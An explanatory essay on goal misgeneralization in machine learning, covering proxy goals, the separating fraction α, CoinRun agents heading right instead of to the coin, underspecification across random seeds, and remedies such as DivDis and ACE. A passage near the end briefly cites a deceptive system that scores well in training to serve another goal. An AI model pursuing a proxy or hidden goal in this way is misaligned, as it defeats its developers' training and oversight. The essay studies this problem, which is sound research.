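# Perfectly and imperfectly correlated proxy goals, and when more training data of the same kind helps

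## Proxy goals and the examples that separate them from intended goals

Machine learning developers usually specify the behaviour they want indirectly, by supplying examples or an environment that gives numerical rewards. A training algorithm then adjusts the system until it scores well. The *training distribution* describes how often the source of the examples produces each kind. The *intended goal* is what the developers want the system to predict or pursue. A *proxy* is another goal, or a feature of the input, that agrees with the intended goal on most or all training examples but can differ from it elsewhere. A system that has learned a proxy may score as well in training as one that has learned the intended goal, then behave differently when its surroundings change. The extent to which more training data can prevent this depends largely on whether the training distribution includes situations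 where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard illustration is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. A program generated 100,000 training levels with widely varying layouts, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward throughout training. The trained agent reached the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

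The agent could still get through the level, but it headed for the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. An agent trained on a reward R earns little of R in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward R′. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. Their formal version compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour in the new environment. In the first, the agent is pursuing some reward, and in the second, it is following a fixed table of responses to what it observes. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the behaviour is more probable under the first explanation and the intended reward is low. They calculated this in a grid world, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable for larger problems, so in practice researchers infer the proxy from what the agent does.

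That inference requires care, because proxies can coincide with one another as well as with the intended goal. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than just moving right. To check, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall, and it kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it got that far.

The reward in these experiments was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) stresses that a system can pursue an undesired goal even when the specification is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction, using "goal misspecification" only for cases where the goal that a developer or user supplies is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one.

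### Separating examples

A *separating example* is a training example on which the proxy and the intended goal require different answers. The *separating fraction*, α, is the share of such examples in the training distribution. A dataset of n examples will contain about αn of them, and their exact number is the *separating count*, n_min. A proxy is *perfectly correlated* with the intended goal if α = 0 and *imperfectly correlated* if α is above 0. Papers on image classifiers call separating examples minority examples or, as in *Learning from Failure* (2020), "bias-conflicting" samples.

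For reinforcement learning, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, gave the idea an exact form. Let θ stand for a level and π for a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Let V_true(π, θ) be the total reward that π can expect in θ under the true goal (their term for the intended goal), with later rewards discounted, and V_proxy(π, θ) the same quantity under the proxy. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

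argmax_π V_proxy(π, θ) ⊆ argmax_π V_true(π, θ)

Training in such a level can never penalize a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. A level is *C-distinguishing*, for a constant C ≥ 0, if at least one proxy-optimal policy falls short of the best achievable true return by more than C. With C = 0, every level is one or the other. With a larger C, some levels can fall in between, where some proxy-optimal policy falls short of the best true return, but none does so by more than C.

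The running example is a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top-left corner, with "go to the corner" as the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if the cheese is in that corner and distinguishing if it is at the opposite end. If two equally short routes lead to the corner and the cheese lies on one of them, some proxy-optimal policies pick it up and others miss it. The definition counts this level as distinguishing, even though a mouse that happens to take the route with the cheese will never receive a penalty for ignoring cheese. The full term is therefore "possibly proxy C-distinguishing".

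The training distribution places probability α on C-distinguishing levels, and the deployment distribution places probability β on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues focus mainly on α very close to zero and β very close to one, where training provides almost no correction even though it is needed on almost every level after deployment.

### Four cases

Image classifiers often learn to recognize cows partly by the grass around them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses this as an example of shortcut learning. If the intended goal is to detect cows and the proxy is to detect grass, the photographs that separate the two show a cow without grass or grass without a cow.

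Suppose that in the source every cow stands on grass and no other picture has grass in it. Then α = 0, and no sample of any size contains a contradiction. The same is true of CoinRun when the coin is always at the right end, and of a toy problem from Geirhos and colleagues in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of an image and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned the positions instead of the shapes, and it did very well on new images from the same source, which had the same pattern. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) compares a question-answering agent that reports what it believes with one that gives whatever answer its human evaluators would judge true. If the evaluators judge correctly throughout training, both agents earn full reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy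 based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest agent.

With α = 0, what a system learns depends on its *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions before others. This is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained maze agents on objects with a fixed colour and shape, but their agents tended to follow shape.

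If one photograph in 10,000 breaks the pattern (α = 0.0001), the chance that a sample of n = 1,000 contains no separating photograph is (1 − α)ⁿ = 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The proxy matches the intended goal on every photograph in such a sample, so the learner has no more evidence to tell the two goals apart than if α were zero. But because α is not zero, drawing more photographs would eventually produce some that contradict the proxy.

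Among a million photographs from the same source, about 100 will be separating examples, and the other 999,900 or so will fit the proxy. The exceptions are enough to rule out "grass means cow" as an exact rule, but they don't determine how a learner will accommodate them. It might change its rule, or it might keep the rule for everything else and fit each exception using some incidental detail of the picture.

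In the remaining case, the separating photographs are present but their labels are wrong. Suppose the people labelling the million photographs worked from thumbnails and marked "cow" wherever they saw green. The hundred pictures still separate the two goals, but the labels now favor the proxy, and every further picture labelled this way counts against the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly exclude this case by assuming that the reward reliably distinguishes levels, though they grant that real reward functions may fail in such cases. This kind of error is a form of misspecification, not goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment of this sort, in which AI systems trained on feedback about their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them without becoming more accurate.

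Whether α is zero or slightly positive affects the choice of remedy. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) altered several standard benchmarks so that the misleading feature predicted the label without exception. Methods designed for milder correlations were expected to fail there. Much of the field's vocabulary also assumes the milder case. In the survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the formal definition of a spurious correlation requires the misleading attribute to occur with more than one label in the training set, which a perfectly correlated proxy never does.

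### Groups, and what average accuracy hides

To measure reliance on a proxy, researchers sort examples into *groups*, one for each combination of correct label and proxy feature. The cow problem has four groups: cows on grass, cows elsewhere, grass without cows, and pictures with neither. The second and third are small and contain all the separating examples. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, uses a small group of this kind as a test. It selects training texts that contain a suspicious cue but have a different correct label from the one the cue suggests. It then checks whether the classifier predicts the suggested label more often on these texts than it does when the cue is absent.

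*Ordinary training*, or empirical risk minimization, chooses the model h that minimizes the average loss over the training set,

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label and ℓ a penalty for predicting badly. Every example has the same weight, so a group matters in proportion to its size. Average accuracy has the same property. If p_g is the share of group g and acc_g the model's accuracy on it, the average is Σ p_g · acc_g. *Worst-group accuracy* is the smallest of the acc_g, whatever the size of the group.

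Average accuracy can be very different from accuracy on the separating examples. A classifier that relies only on whether there is grass is right on every example except the separating ones, which are a fraction α of the data, so its average accuracy is 1 − α. If one photograph in 10,000 is a separating example, its average accuracy is 99.99%, but its accuracy on cows away from grass is zero. A perfect cow detector would score only 0.01 percentage points higher on average, a difference that ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide.

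Real classifiers usually fall between these extremes. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured test accuracy after ordinary training. It was 97.3% on average and 60.0% for the worst group on bird photographs, and 94.8% on average and 41.1% for the worst group on celebrity faces. Picking the model with the best overall score does not help much. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports classifiers tuned on overall validation accuracy that were almost perfect on the large groups and failed almost completely on the small ones. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that enlarging a model well past the point where it fits its training data can lower average test error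 while raising error on minority groups.

When α = 0 the small groups are empty, so worst-group accuracy on data from the same source cannot be used to detect a proxy goal. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) make the more general point in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a held-out test can certify only aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. Many different predictors can satisfy such a test equally well. D'Amour and colleagues found that models differing only in the random seed used for training could score alike on it but perform differently on tests designed to probe particular behaviours.

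### Two meanings of "more data"

"More data" can mean more examples drawn from the same source. Adding such *same-distribution data* does not change α, so the number of separating examples grows in proportion to n. Ten times as many photographs will include about ten times as many examples that contradict the proxy, and about ten times as many that fit it. If α is zero, the number of separating examples stays at zero.

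More data can also mean data from a new source, which can change α. If a dataset has a million photographs in which the proxy never fails, adding 10,000 from a coastal region, half of them separating, raises α from zero to about 0.5%. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) states that a model can tell spurious features from dependable ones only if the training set contains samples in which the correlation fails. Earlier researchers collected data from several environments for that purpose. But a new source may not change α. Photographs from a second inland farm with the same habits would enlarge the dataset and leave α at zero.

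Training data can vary in obvious ways and still fail to separate a proxy goal from the intended one. CoinRun's designers built its generated levels to force agents to generalize, and the agents did learn to handle unfamiliar layouts, but more layouts with the coin at the right end could not teach them to pursue the coin rather than the right end. Langosco and colleagues concluded that "diversity of a different sort" was needed, and goal misgeneralization became much rarer once they moved the coin in a small share of the training levels. Geirhos and colleagues similarly observe that image datasets have grown by orders of magnitude without eliminating opportunities for shortcuts.

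D'Amour and colleagues describe another case where more data from the same distribution cannot help, even though α is above zero. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge cancerous, and they may base that judgement on information missing from the photograph. The most accurate predictor for those photographs has to use the ink, so even a perfect learner with unlimited data from the same clinics would keep using it. In the cow problem, by contrast, the animal alone is enough to determine the label, so the intended rule is also the most accurate one.

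In practice, both meanings often apply at once. A web crawl ten times larger than the last one also reaches new websites, so its α may well be different. If a report says that a model relied less on a shortcut as its dataset grew, readers can't tell whether the cause was the dataset's size or a change in α unless someone counted the separating examples before and after.

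## Why more data cannot rule out a perfectly correlated proxy

If cows and grass always appear together in the training pictures, the rules "find the cows" and "find the grass" fit every picture equally well, so more pictures of the same kind cannot provide evidence for one rule over the other. This follows from the definition of α and Bayes' rule alone, and it holds for any learner, however capable.

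### Equal losses and equal likelihoods

Let G be the intended goal and H a proxy with α = 0, so that G(x) = H(x) for every input x that the training distribution can produce.

1. On a sample of n examples, G and H give the same n answers.
2. Each example therefore costs G and H the same loss, and their average losses are equal for every n and every loss function. This also holds on a held-out test set from the same source.
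3. If D is the sample, P(D | G) = P(D | H), so the likelihood ratio between the two goals is 1.
4. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds:

P(G | D) / P(H | D) = 1 × P(G) / P(H)

For example, suppose a learner starts with a probability of 25% on the cow rule and 75% on the grass rule, and the people labelling the pictures make random mistakes on 5% of them. Under either rule, a correct label has probability 0.95 and a mistaken one 0.05. For 1,000 pictures with 50 mistakes, the log-likelihood under both rules is 950 ln 0.95 + 50 ln 0.05, or about −198.5. For a billion pictures with 50 million mistakes, it is about −198.5 million under both. Because the two rules have equal log-likelihoods in each case, the learner still assigns the cow rule a probability of 25%.

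The extra pictures can still eliminate imperfectly correlated proxies. A third rule, "find the fence", might match the intended answer on 99% of pictures, and a large sample would rule it out. More data cannot eliminate the rules that match the intended answer on every picture. A large sample can also help developers assess a proxy they already suspect. If they find no separating example among n pictures, they can be 95% confident that α is below roughly 3/n, which is 0.3% for a thousand pictures and three in a billion for a billion. The longer they search without finding a separating example, the less reason they have to expect one from the same source.

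*Diversify and Disambiguate* considers the set of all functions whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most ε. If the correlation is complete, a classifier based on the proxy belongs to this set even at ε = 0, and it makes the same predictions as the intended classifier on all data from that distribution. Langosco and colleagues connect the problem to inverse reinforcement learning, where the task is to infer a reward from an agent's behaviour. Researchers in that field use the term "experimental unidentifiability" for cases where the observed behaviour is optimal under two rewards that would require different behaviour in some other situation.

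D'Amour and colleagues give an example that uses a simulated epidemic rather than a neural network. The epidemic has a transmission rate β, and people stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Case counts from this period determine this difference but not β and D separately. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. In the standard model, the first pair leads to a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak below 5%. In the simulations, models that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The arbitrary starting value of D in the fitting procedure determined the forecast.

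### What decides between tied goals

Training still produces one system, so something other than the evidence has to determine which one, and inductive bias is part of the explanation. In the yellow-line maze of Langosco and colleagues, the line appeared in a random place in each training maze, so no location could serve as a proxy. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" were both exactly right on every level. When the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it preferred the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). The agent misgeneralized if the designers wanted it to go to lines, but did well if they wanted it to go to yellow things, and the training reward is identical in both cases.

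Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found it only roughly true that such agents prefer colour to shape. The original test was uneven because shrinking the maze image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. So they redrew the objects in pure colours, used small mazes without dead ends, and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, here the network's initial weights and the particular mazes.

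Most of the 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line in the test was green, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. This is probably because the agent receives an image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red grid or the green one, and both work perfectly in training. An agent that uses the green grid will go to a green line, which looks like a preference for shape. When agents were offered a red line and a green line on a plain black background, they split roughly evenly between the two. Their preference between these lines accounted for about 56% of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line, so the colour channel explains much of that choice but not all of it.

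I think it matters that the tied proxies included one that no designer would have thought to list, and that changing only the random seed could change which proxy the model learned.

Of 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

Different proxies can emerge even within one agent. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated the reward still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was highest next to the end wall, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The test with the passable wall had shown that the actor kept moving right. The same levels and reward had therefore produced "reach the wall" in the critic and "go right" in the actor.

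### Underspecification in larger models

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on its held-out test. They checked for this by comparing copies of a model that differed only in the random seed. The copies should all fail in the same way if the training data forced every model into the same shortcut, but should differ if the data allowed other solutions.

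The copies differed much more on altered photographs than on ordinary ones. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. Thirty copies of a bigger model, BiT, were fine-tuned from a network already trained on the far larger JFT-300M collection. They averaged 86.2% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points, and 46.2% on photographs with altered contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The bigger model and its extra data raised accuracy on every test, but chance still markedly affected how each copy classified unfamiliar pictures.

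For language, the team trained BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words, from scratch five times, and fine-tuned each version 20 times. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. Their scores varied much more on HANS, a test in which shared words no longer predict that one sentence follows from the other. The models' ranks on the two tests were almost uncorrelated (0.07).

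Another task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The team measured whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other occupations. Across the copies, the correlation between these gender associations and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The copies' scores on the task itself ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90.

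Underspecification is broader than a perfectly correlated proxy because it requires only similar losses, not identical ones. In the sentence task, for example, pairs with a "follows from" label only tend to share words. These experiments therefore don't measure what happens at exactly α = 0. They do show that the seed can affect which shortcuts a model uses even when the losses are only nearly equal. When the losses are exactly equal, the training data provides even less basis for favoring one solution over another.

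### Whether better concepts would help

More data also improves a model's internal representations. A network trained on a billion photographs may represent cows far better than one trained on a thousand, which could make the intended rule easier to learn. Enough data might therefore seem to favour the intended goal, even without separating examples.

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which had learned from about 30 billion. In each of 20 tasks, they fine-tuned every model to sort sentences into two classes, using examples that fitted a grammatical rule and a superficial one equally well. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while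 sentences in the second class had neither property. Test sentences had one property without the other.

Models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly followed the superficial rule. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words consistently leaned towards the grammatical rule, and even it often chose the superficial one. Most of the smaller models could learn a grammatical rule when Warstadt and colleagues gave them unambiguous examples of it, so their trouble was mostly not a lack of concepts. However, models pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four grammatical features. Learning to represent a feature took much less data than learning to prefer it.

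So more data can change which of two tied goals a model learns. But the additional data in this experiment was general text, which left the ambiguous examples as ambiguous as before. In Bayesian terms, pretraining changed the prior odds and left the likelihood ratio at 1. This helped only because the researchers wanted the model to learn the grammatical rule. If they had wanted it to detect the word "the", the same pretraining would have made it worse at the task, with the same training examples and labels.

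Human text may well be a reasonable guide to the kinds of rule people usually intend, and a prior drawn from it may well be right more often than not. This is a reason to care about pretraining, but relying on that prior still assumes that the intended goal resembles what is common in the text. The experiment also shows that a better prior reduces the amount of separating evidence a model needs. When the researchers replaced a small share of the ambiguous examples with ones that separate the two rules, models pretrained on a billion words switched to the grammatical rule at a share between 0.1% and 0.3%. Models pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%.

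*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found a similar limit in models trained on documents about a charter of desired conduct before fine-tuning. The documents helped with clauses that the fine-tuning examples did not cover, but inconsistently. By default, the documents included demonstrations of models following those clauses. When the researchers replaced the demonstrations with the same amount of text describing compliance in general terms, the benefit shrank in both models, so some of the apparent generalization from principles had depended on direct examples.

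### Information that breaks the tie

Telling the candidate goals apart requires an input on which they disagree and a way to find out which answer is right. After a billion photographs from the original source, the learner's probability for the cow rule was still 25%. Now suppose it gets one photograph of a cow on sand, labeled "cow". With a 5% rate of mistakes, this label has probability 0.95 under the cow rule and 0.05 under the grass rule, a likelihood ratio of 19, so the probability of the cow rule rises to about 86%.

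Designers who control a training environment can add such cases directly, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. Otherwise, unlabelled examples from another source can show where the candidates disagree, and a few well-chosen labels can then distinguish between them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (DivDis) uses this approach. In its running example, the labelled training data shows cows on grass and camels on sand, and the unlabelled pictures come from a source where either animal can appear on either background.

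In the first stage, DivDis trains a single network with two or more output heads, each of which makes its own prediction. The training objective has three parts:

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

L_xent is the ordinary loss of head fᵢ on the labelled pictures, so every head has to fit the training data. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled pictures, a measure of how much knowing one prediction helps in guessing the other. L_reg keeps a head from giving nearly every unlabelled picture the same label. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the last two parts.

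Minimising the mutual information between the heads' predictions works better than simply rewarding disagreement. If the four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the unlabelled set, and one head classifies by animal and the other by background, their predictions are independent and the mutual information is zero. If both classify by background, it is one bit. If one head classifies by background and the other always gives the opposite answer, they disagree on every picture, but the mutual information is again one bit because both predictions depend only on the background.

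In the second stage, DivDis ranks the unlabelled pictures by how strongly the heads disagree. A person labels the few at the top, and DivDis keeps the head that gets most of them right. Sometimes a person can choose a head without any new labels, by looking at a map of the image regions that each head relies on. The choice then depends on the person's knowledge of which region matters.

The main test used bird photographs in which, during training, waterbirds always appeared against water and landbirds against land. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for a pair of independently trained networks. Adding the selection stage to that pair raised its accuracy only to 36.0%. Selection helps little if every candidate relies on the background, so varying the seed could not replace training the heads to differ. With four labels from the new source, DivDis also did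 better than two other fine-tuning methods did with 128. In another test, each input joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. Methods designed for milder correlations did no better than chance (50%), while DivDis exceeded 75%.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to reinforcement learning in *CoinRun*. Their agent first trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, where it received no reward. It mostly moved right, and stored images from the first 50 time steps of each level. The Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right end and the other to getting the coin.

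A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of the two candidates. In the other version, a person saw two images, each scoring highly under a different candidate, and picked the one that showed success, which gave the agent a single bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels, using the candidate matching that image as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
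|---|---|
| Simple policy that always heads right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with one human choice | 71.70% |

The first row is the baseline for the others, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it on the way. The standard agent scored 3.6 points above that baseline, and the ACE agent scored 16.2 points above it. In at least one level, the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one game, and because ACE is proprietary, the paper does not explain how the algorithm arrived at those two candidates out of all the rewards that fitted the training data. The method also depends on the human choosing the right candidate, which may not happen if human approval is itself the proxy.

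The hard part is finding suitable candidates. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, studied DivDis and a similar method, D-BAT, which trains models one after another and pushes each new one to disagree with those before it. To isolate this step, they assumed that the best candidate would always be selected. They then varied how often the proxy gave the right answer on the unlabelled data. In the digit-and-photograph task, DivDis worked best when the proxy was right half the time, and D-BAT when it was always wrong. At other rates, a method's accuracy could drop by up to 30 percentage points. As the proxy's success rate on the unlabelled data approached 100%, both methods fell to chance. When α = 0, the proxy is always right on unlabelled data from the original source, so collecting more of it does not help these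 methods.

Benoit and colleagues also proved that diversity alone guarantees very little. Suppose two new pictures both show cows, and three candidates label them (cow, camel), (camel, cow) and (camel, camel). Any two candidates agree on at most one picture, so the set is diverse, but no candidate gets more than one picture right. In general, for any number m of new examples with two possible labels, there are 2m − 1 candidates that differ from one another this much and still do no better than guessing.

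In practice, these methods work because of the network's inductive bias, which again depends on choices the training data does not determine. Replacing the best architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered performance by 10 to 20 points, and training more than two candidates did not make up the difference. The best network also depended on the unlabelled data. With one unlabelled set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using ResNet18, an image network. With another unlabelled set and the same labelled training data, the fully connected network reached 55.4% and ResNet18 reached 77.0%.

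## How evidence against an imperfect proxy grows with the dataset

When α is above zero, a larger dataset contains more pictures that contradict the grass rule, but their effect on average loss does not grow. Whether more data removes the proxy therefore depends on whether the learner responds to the number of these pictures or to their effect on average loss.

### A growing count and a fixed average cost

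If α is 0.1%, the expected number of separating examples is 10 in a dataset of 10,000, 1,000 in a dataset of a million, and 100,000 in a dataset of 100 million. The actual number varies with a standard deviation of about √(αn), so a dataset of 10,000 will usually have between 4 and 16 of them.

The chance of seeing no separating example, (1 − α)ⁿ, is close to e^(−αn) when α is small. This falls to 5% when αn = ln 20, or about 3, so about 3/α examples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. When α is 0.1%, that means about 3,000 examples. With 1,000 examples the chance of seeing none is still 37%, and with 10,000 it is about 1 in 22,000.

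Suppose again that 5% of the pictures in the cow and grass example are mislabelled. On a correctly labelled separating picture, the grass rule's log loss exceeds the cow rule's by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural). On a mislabelled separating picture, the grass rule's loss is lower by the same amount. The grass rule's average excess loss per separating picture is therefore 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94, or about 2.65 nats. The two rules have equal losses on all other pictures.

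| Examples (n) | Expected separating examples (αn) | Total extra loss of the grass rule | Average extra loss per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 26.5 nats | 0.00265 nats |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 2,650 nats | 0.00265 nats |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 265,000 nats | 0.00265 nats |

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss. If it reached the exact minimum, the last column would be enough to reject the grass rule, because any extra average loss makes it worse than the cow rule. But suppose training stops once the average loss is within some tolerance ε of the best achievable. The cow rule's average loss is 0.1985 nats, because of the mislabelled pictures, and the grass rule's is only 1.3% higher. With ε = 0.005 nats, the grass rule is within tolerance at both 10,000 and 100 million examples. In general, a proxy is within tolerance when α times the loss per contradiction is below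 ε, whatever the dataset size n. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for reinforcement learning.

Training runs rarely have an explicit ε, but a limited number of steps can have a similar effect. Networks usually learn from small random batches. If α = 0.1%, a batch of 256 examples has a 77% chance of containing no separating example, whatever the size of the dataset. Over 10,000 such batches, the network sees about 2,560 separating examples in total. If n is 10,000, these are the same ten examples, seen about 256 times each. If n is 100 million, they are almost all different, and the network never sees most of the 100,000 in the dataset. So when the length of training is fixed, a larger dataset makes the separating examples the network sees more varied but doesn't increase their number.

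The common practice of penalising large weights can also keep a model relying on a proxy. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse linear regression on inputs with a core part, which determines the label apart from noise, and a spurious part, which only correlates with the core. The training objective adds λ times the squared size of the weights to the average squared error. If λ = 0 and there are enough examples to determine the weights uniquely, the fitted weights equal the true ones plus an error that averages to zero, so the expected reliance on the spurious part is zero. If λ is above zero, the model generally relies on the spurious part.

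The simplest version of their setting has one core number and one spurious number, each +1 or −1, which disagree in a fraction α of cases. Their correlation is ρ = 1 − 2α. If the label equals the core number plus noise, then as n goes to infinity the fitted weights approach

core: (1 + λ − ρ²) / ((1 + λ)² − ρ²)

spurious: λρ / ((1 + λ)² − ρ²)

With α = 0.1% and λ = 0.01, the core weight is 0.58 and the spurious weight is 0.41, even with unlimited data. Reducing λ to 0.001 changes the weights to 0.83 and 0.17. The model gets the sign right on separating examples in both cases, but with λ = 0.01 its output on them is only 0.17, compared with 0.995 on the other examples. In a model with many more inputs, the sign of such a small output would be easy to reverse.

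More data could still help indirectly, by justifying a smaller penalty. The penalty limits the damage from noise, which matters less as n grows, so the best λ normally falls. Bombari and Mondelli show that the λ that minimizes test loss on the original distribution lies in a range where reliance on the spurious part is positive and increases with λ. Their result requires enough data for the number of input dimensions and a core part whose components are uncorrelated and equally variable. Developers who tune λ for ordinary test performance will therefore get a model that relies partly on the proxy. This is reasonable on data from the original source, where the proxy is informative about the label.

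The same arithmetic limits an optimistic argument about goal misgeneralization. The argument is that a system pursuing something other than the reward will earn less than the maximum in training, so an algorithm that gets close to the maximum will produce a system that behaves safely in deployment. A perfectly correlated proxy is a counterexample because it loses no reward in training. Another is a deceptive system, which performs well in training because this serves some other goal. For an imperfectly correlated proxy, the argument works only if the algorithm's shortfall from the maximum is smaller than the average reward the proxy loses. A proxy that is simpler or easier for the training algorithm to find may persist despite losing a little reward. The argument is sound for an exact optimizer and a proxy that loses reward, but the rarer the contradictions between proxy and reward, the less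 an approximate optimizer gains by dropping the proxy.

### Coincidences disappear sooner

Some features match the labels only because the sample is small. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (Hackstein and Bender, 2025) considers n examples of a rare class, the positives, and a binary feature that is unrelated to the class and present half the time. Each positive after the first has the same feature value as the first with probability ½, so all n share one value with probability 2^(1−n). This probability is 1 in 512 for 10 positives and about 1 in 500,000 for 20. Among a million such features, about 1,950 would have the same value in all of 10 positives, about two would in all of 20, and probably none would in all of 30.

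An irrelevant feature of this kind is effectively a proxy that fails half the time. If 0.1% of cows stand somewhere other than grass, 30 cows have a 97% chance of all being on grass, and it takes about 3,000 cows to have a 95% chance of an exception. A few dozen examples can thus rule out many coincidences while providing little evidence against a correlation that holds in the source. The early gains from a growing dataset may come largely from ruling out coincidences, which would make them a poor guide to how soon further data will include exceptions to a real correlation.

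Examples of the common class, the negatives, can also show that a feature is uninformative, because an irrelevant feature appears in about half of them. Hackstein and Bender expect the benefit of adding negatives to diminish, partly because severe imbalance disrupts training and partly because some proxies, such as a copyright tag, rarely appear among the negatives. They tested this on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, using the hospital as the proxy. The proxy was present in 90% of the 100 positives and 10% of the negatives. Accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and proxy was lowest with equal numbers of positives and negatives. It rose with a moderate surplus of negatives and fell again at 30 negatives per positive.

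### An ideal Bayesian learner

The total extra loss in the table is also the expected evidence for the cow rule. Each nat of difference in total log loss multiplies the odds in favour of the rule with the lower loss by e, about 2.72. Each correctly labelled separating picture multiplies the odds in favour of the cow rule by 19, and each mislabelled one divides them by 19.

Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with odds of a million to one against the cow rule. Overcoming those odds takes ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, of evidence. The average separating picture provides 2.65 nats, so five or six are typically enough. Five correct labels in a row multiply the odds by about 2.5 million. If one of six labels is wrong, it cancels a correct one, and the remaining four multiply the odds by only about 130,000, so the learner needs a little more data. At α = 0.1%, it takes about 6,000 examples to get six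 separating pictures. After 10,000 examples, the expected 26.5 nats would bring the odds to roughly 320,000 to one in favor of the cow rule.

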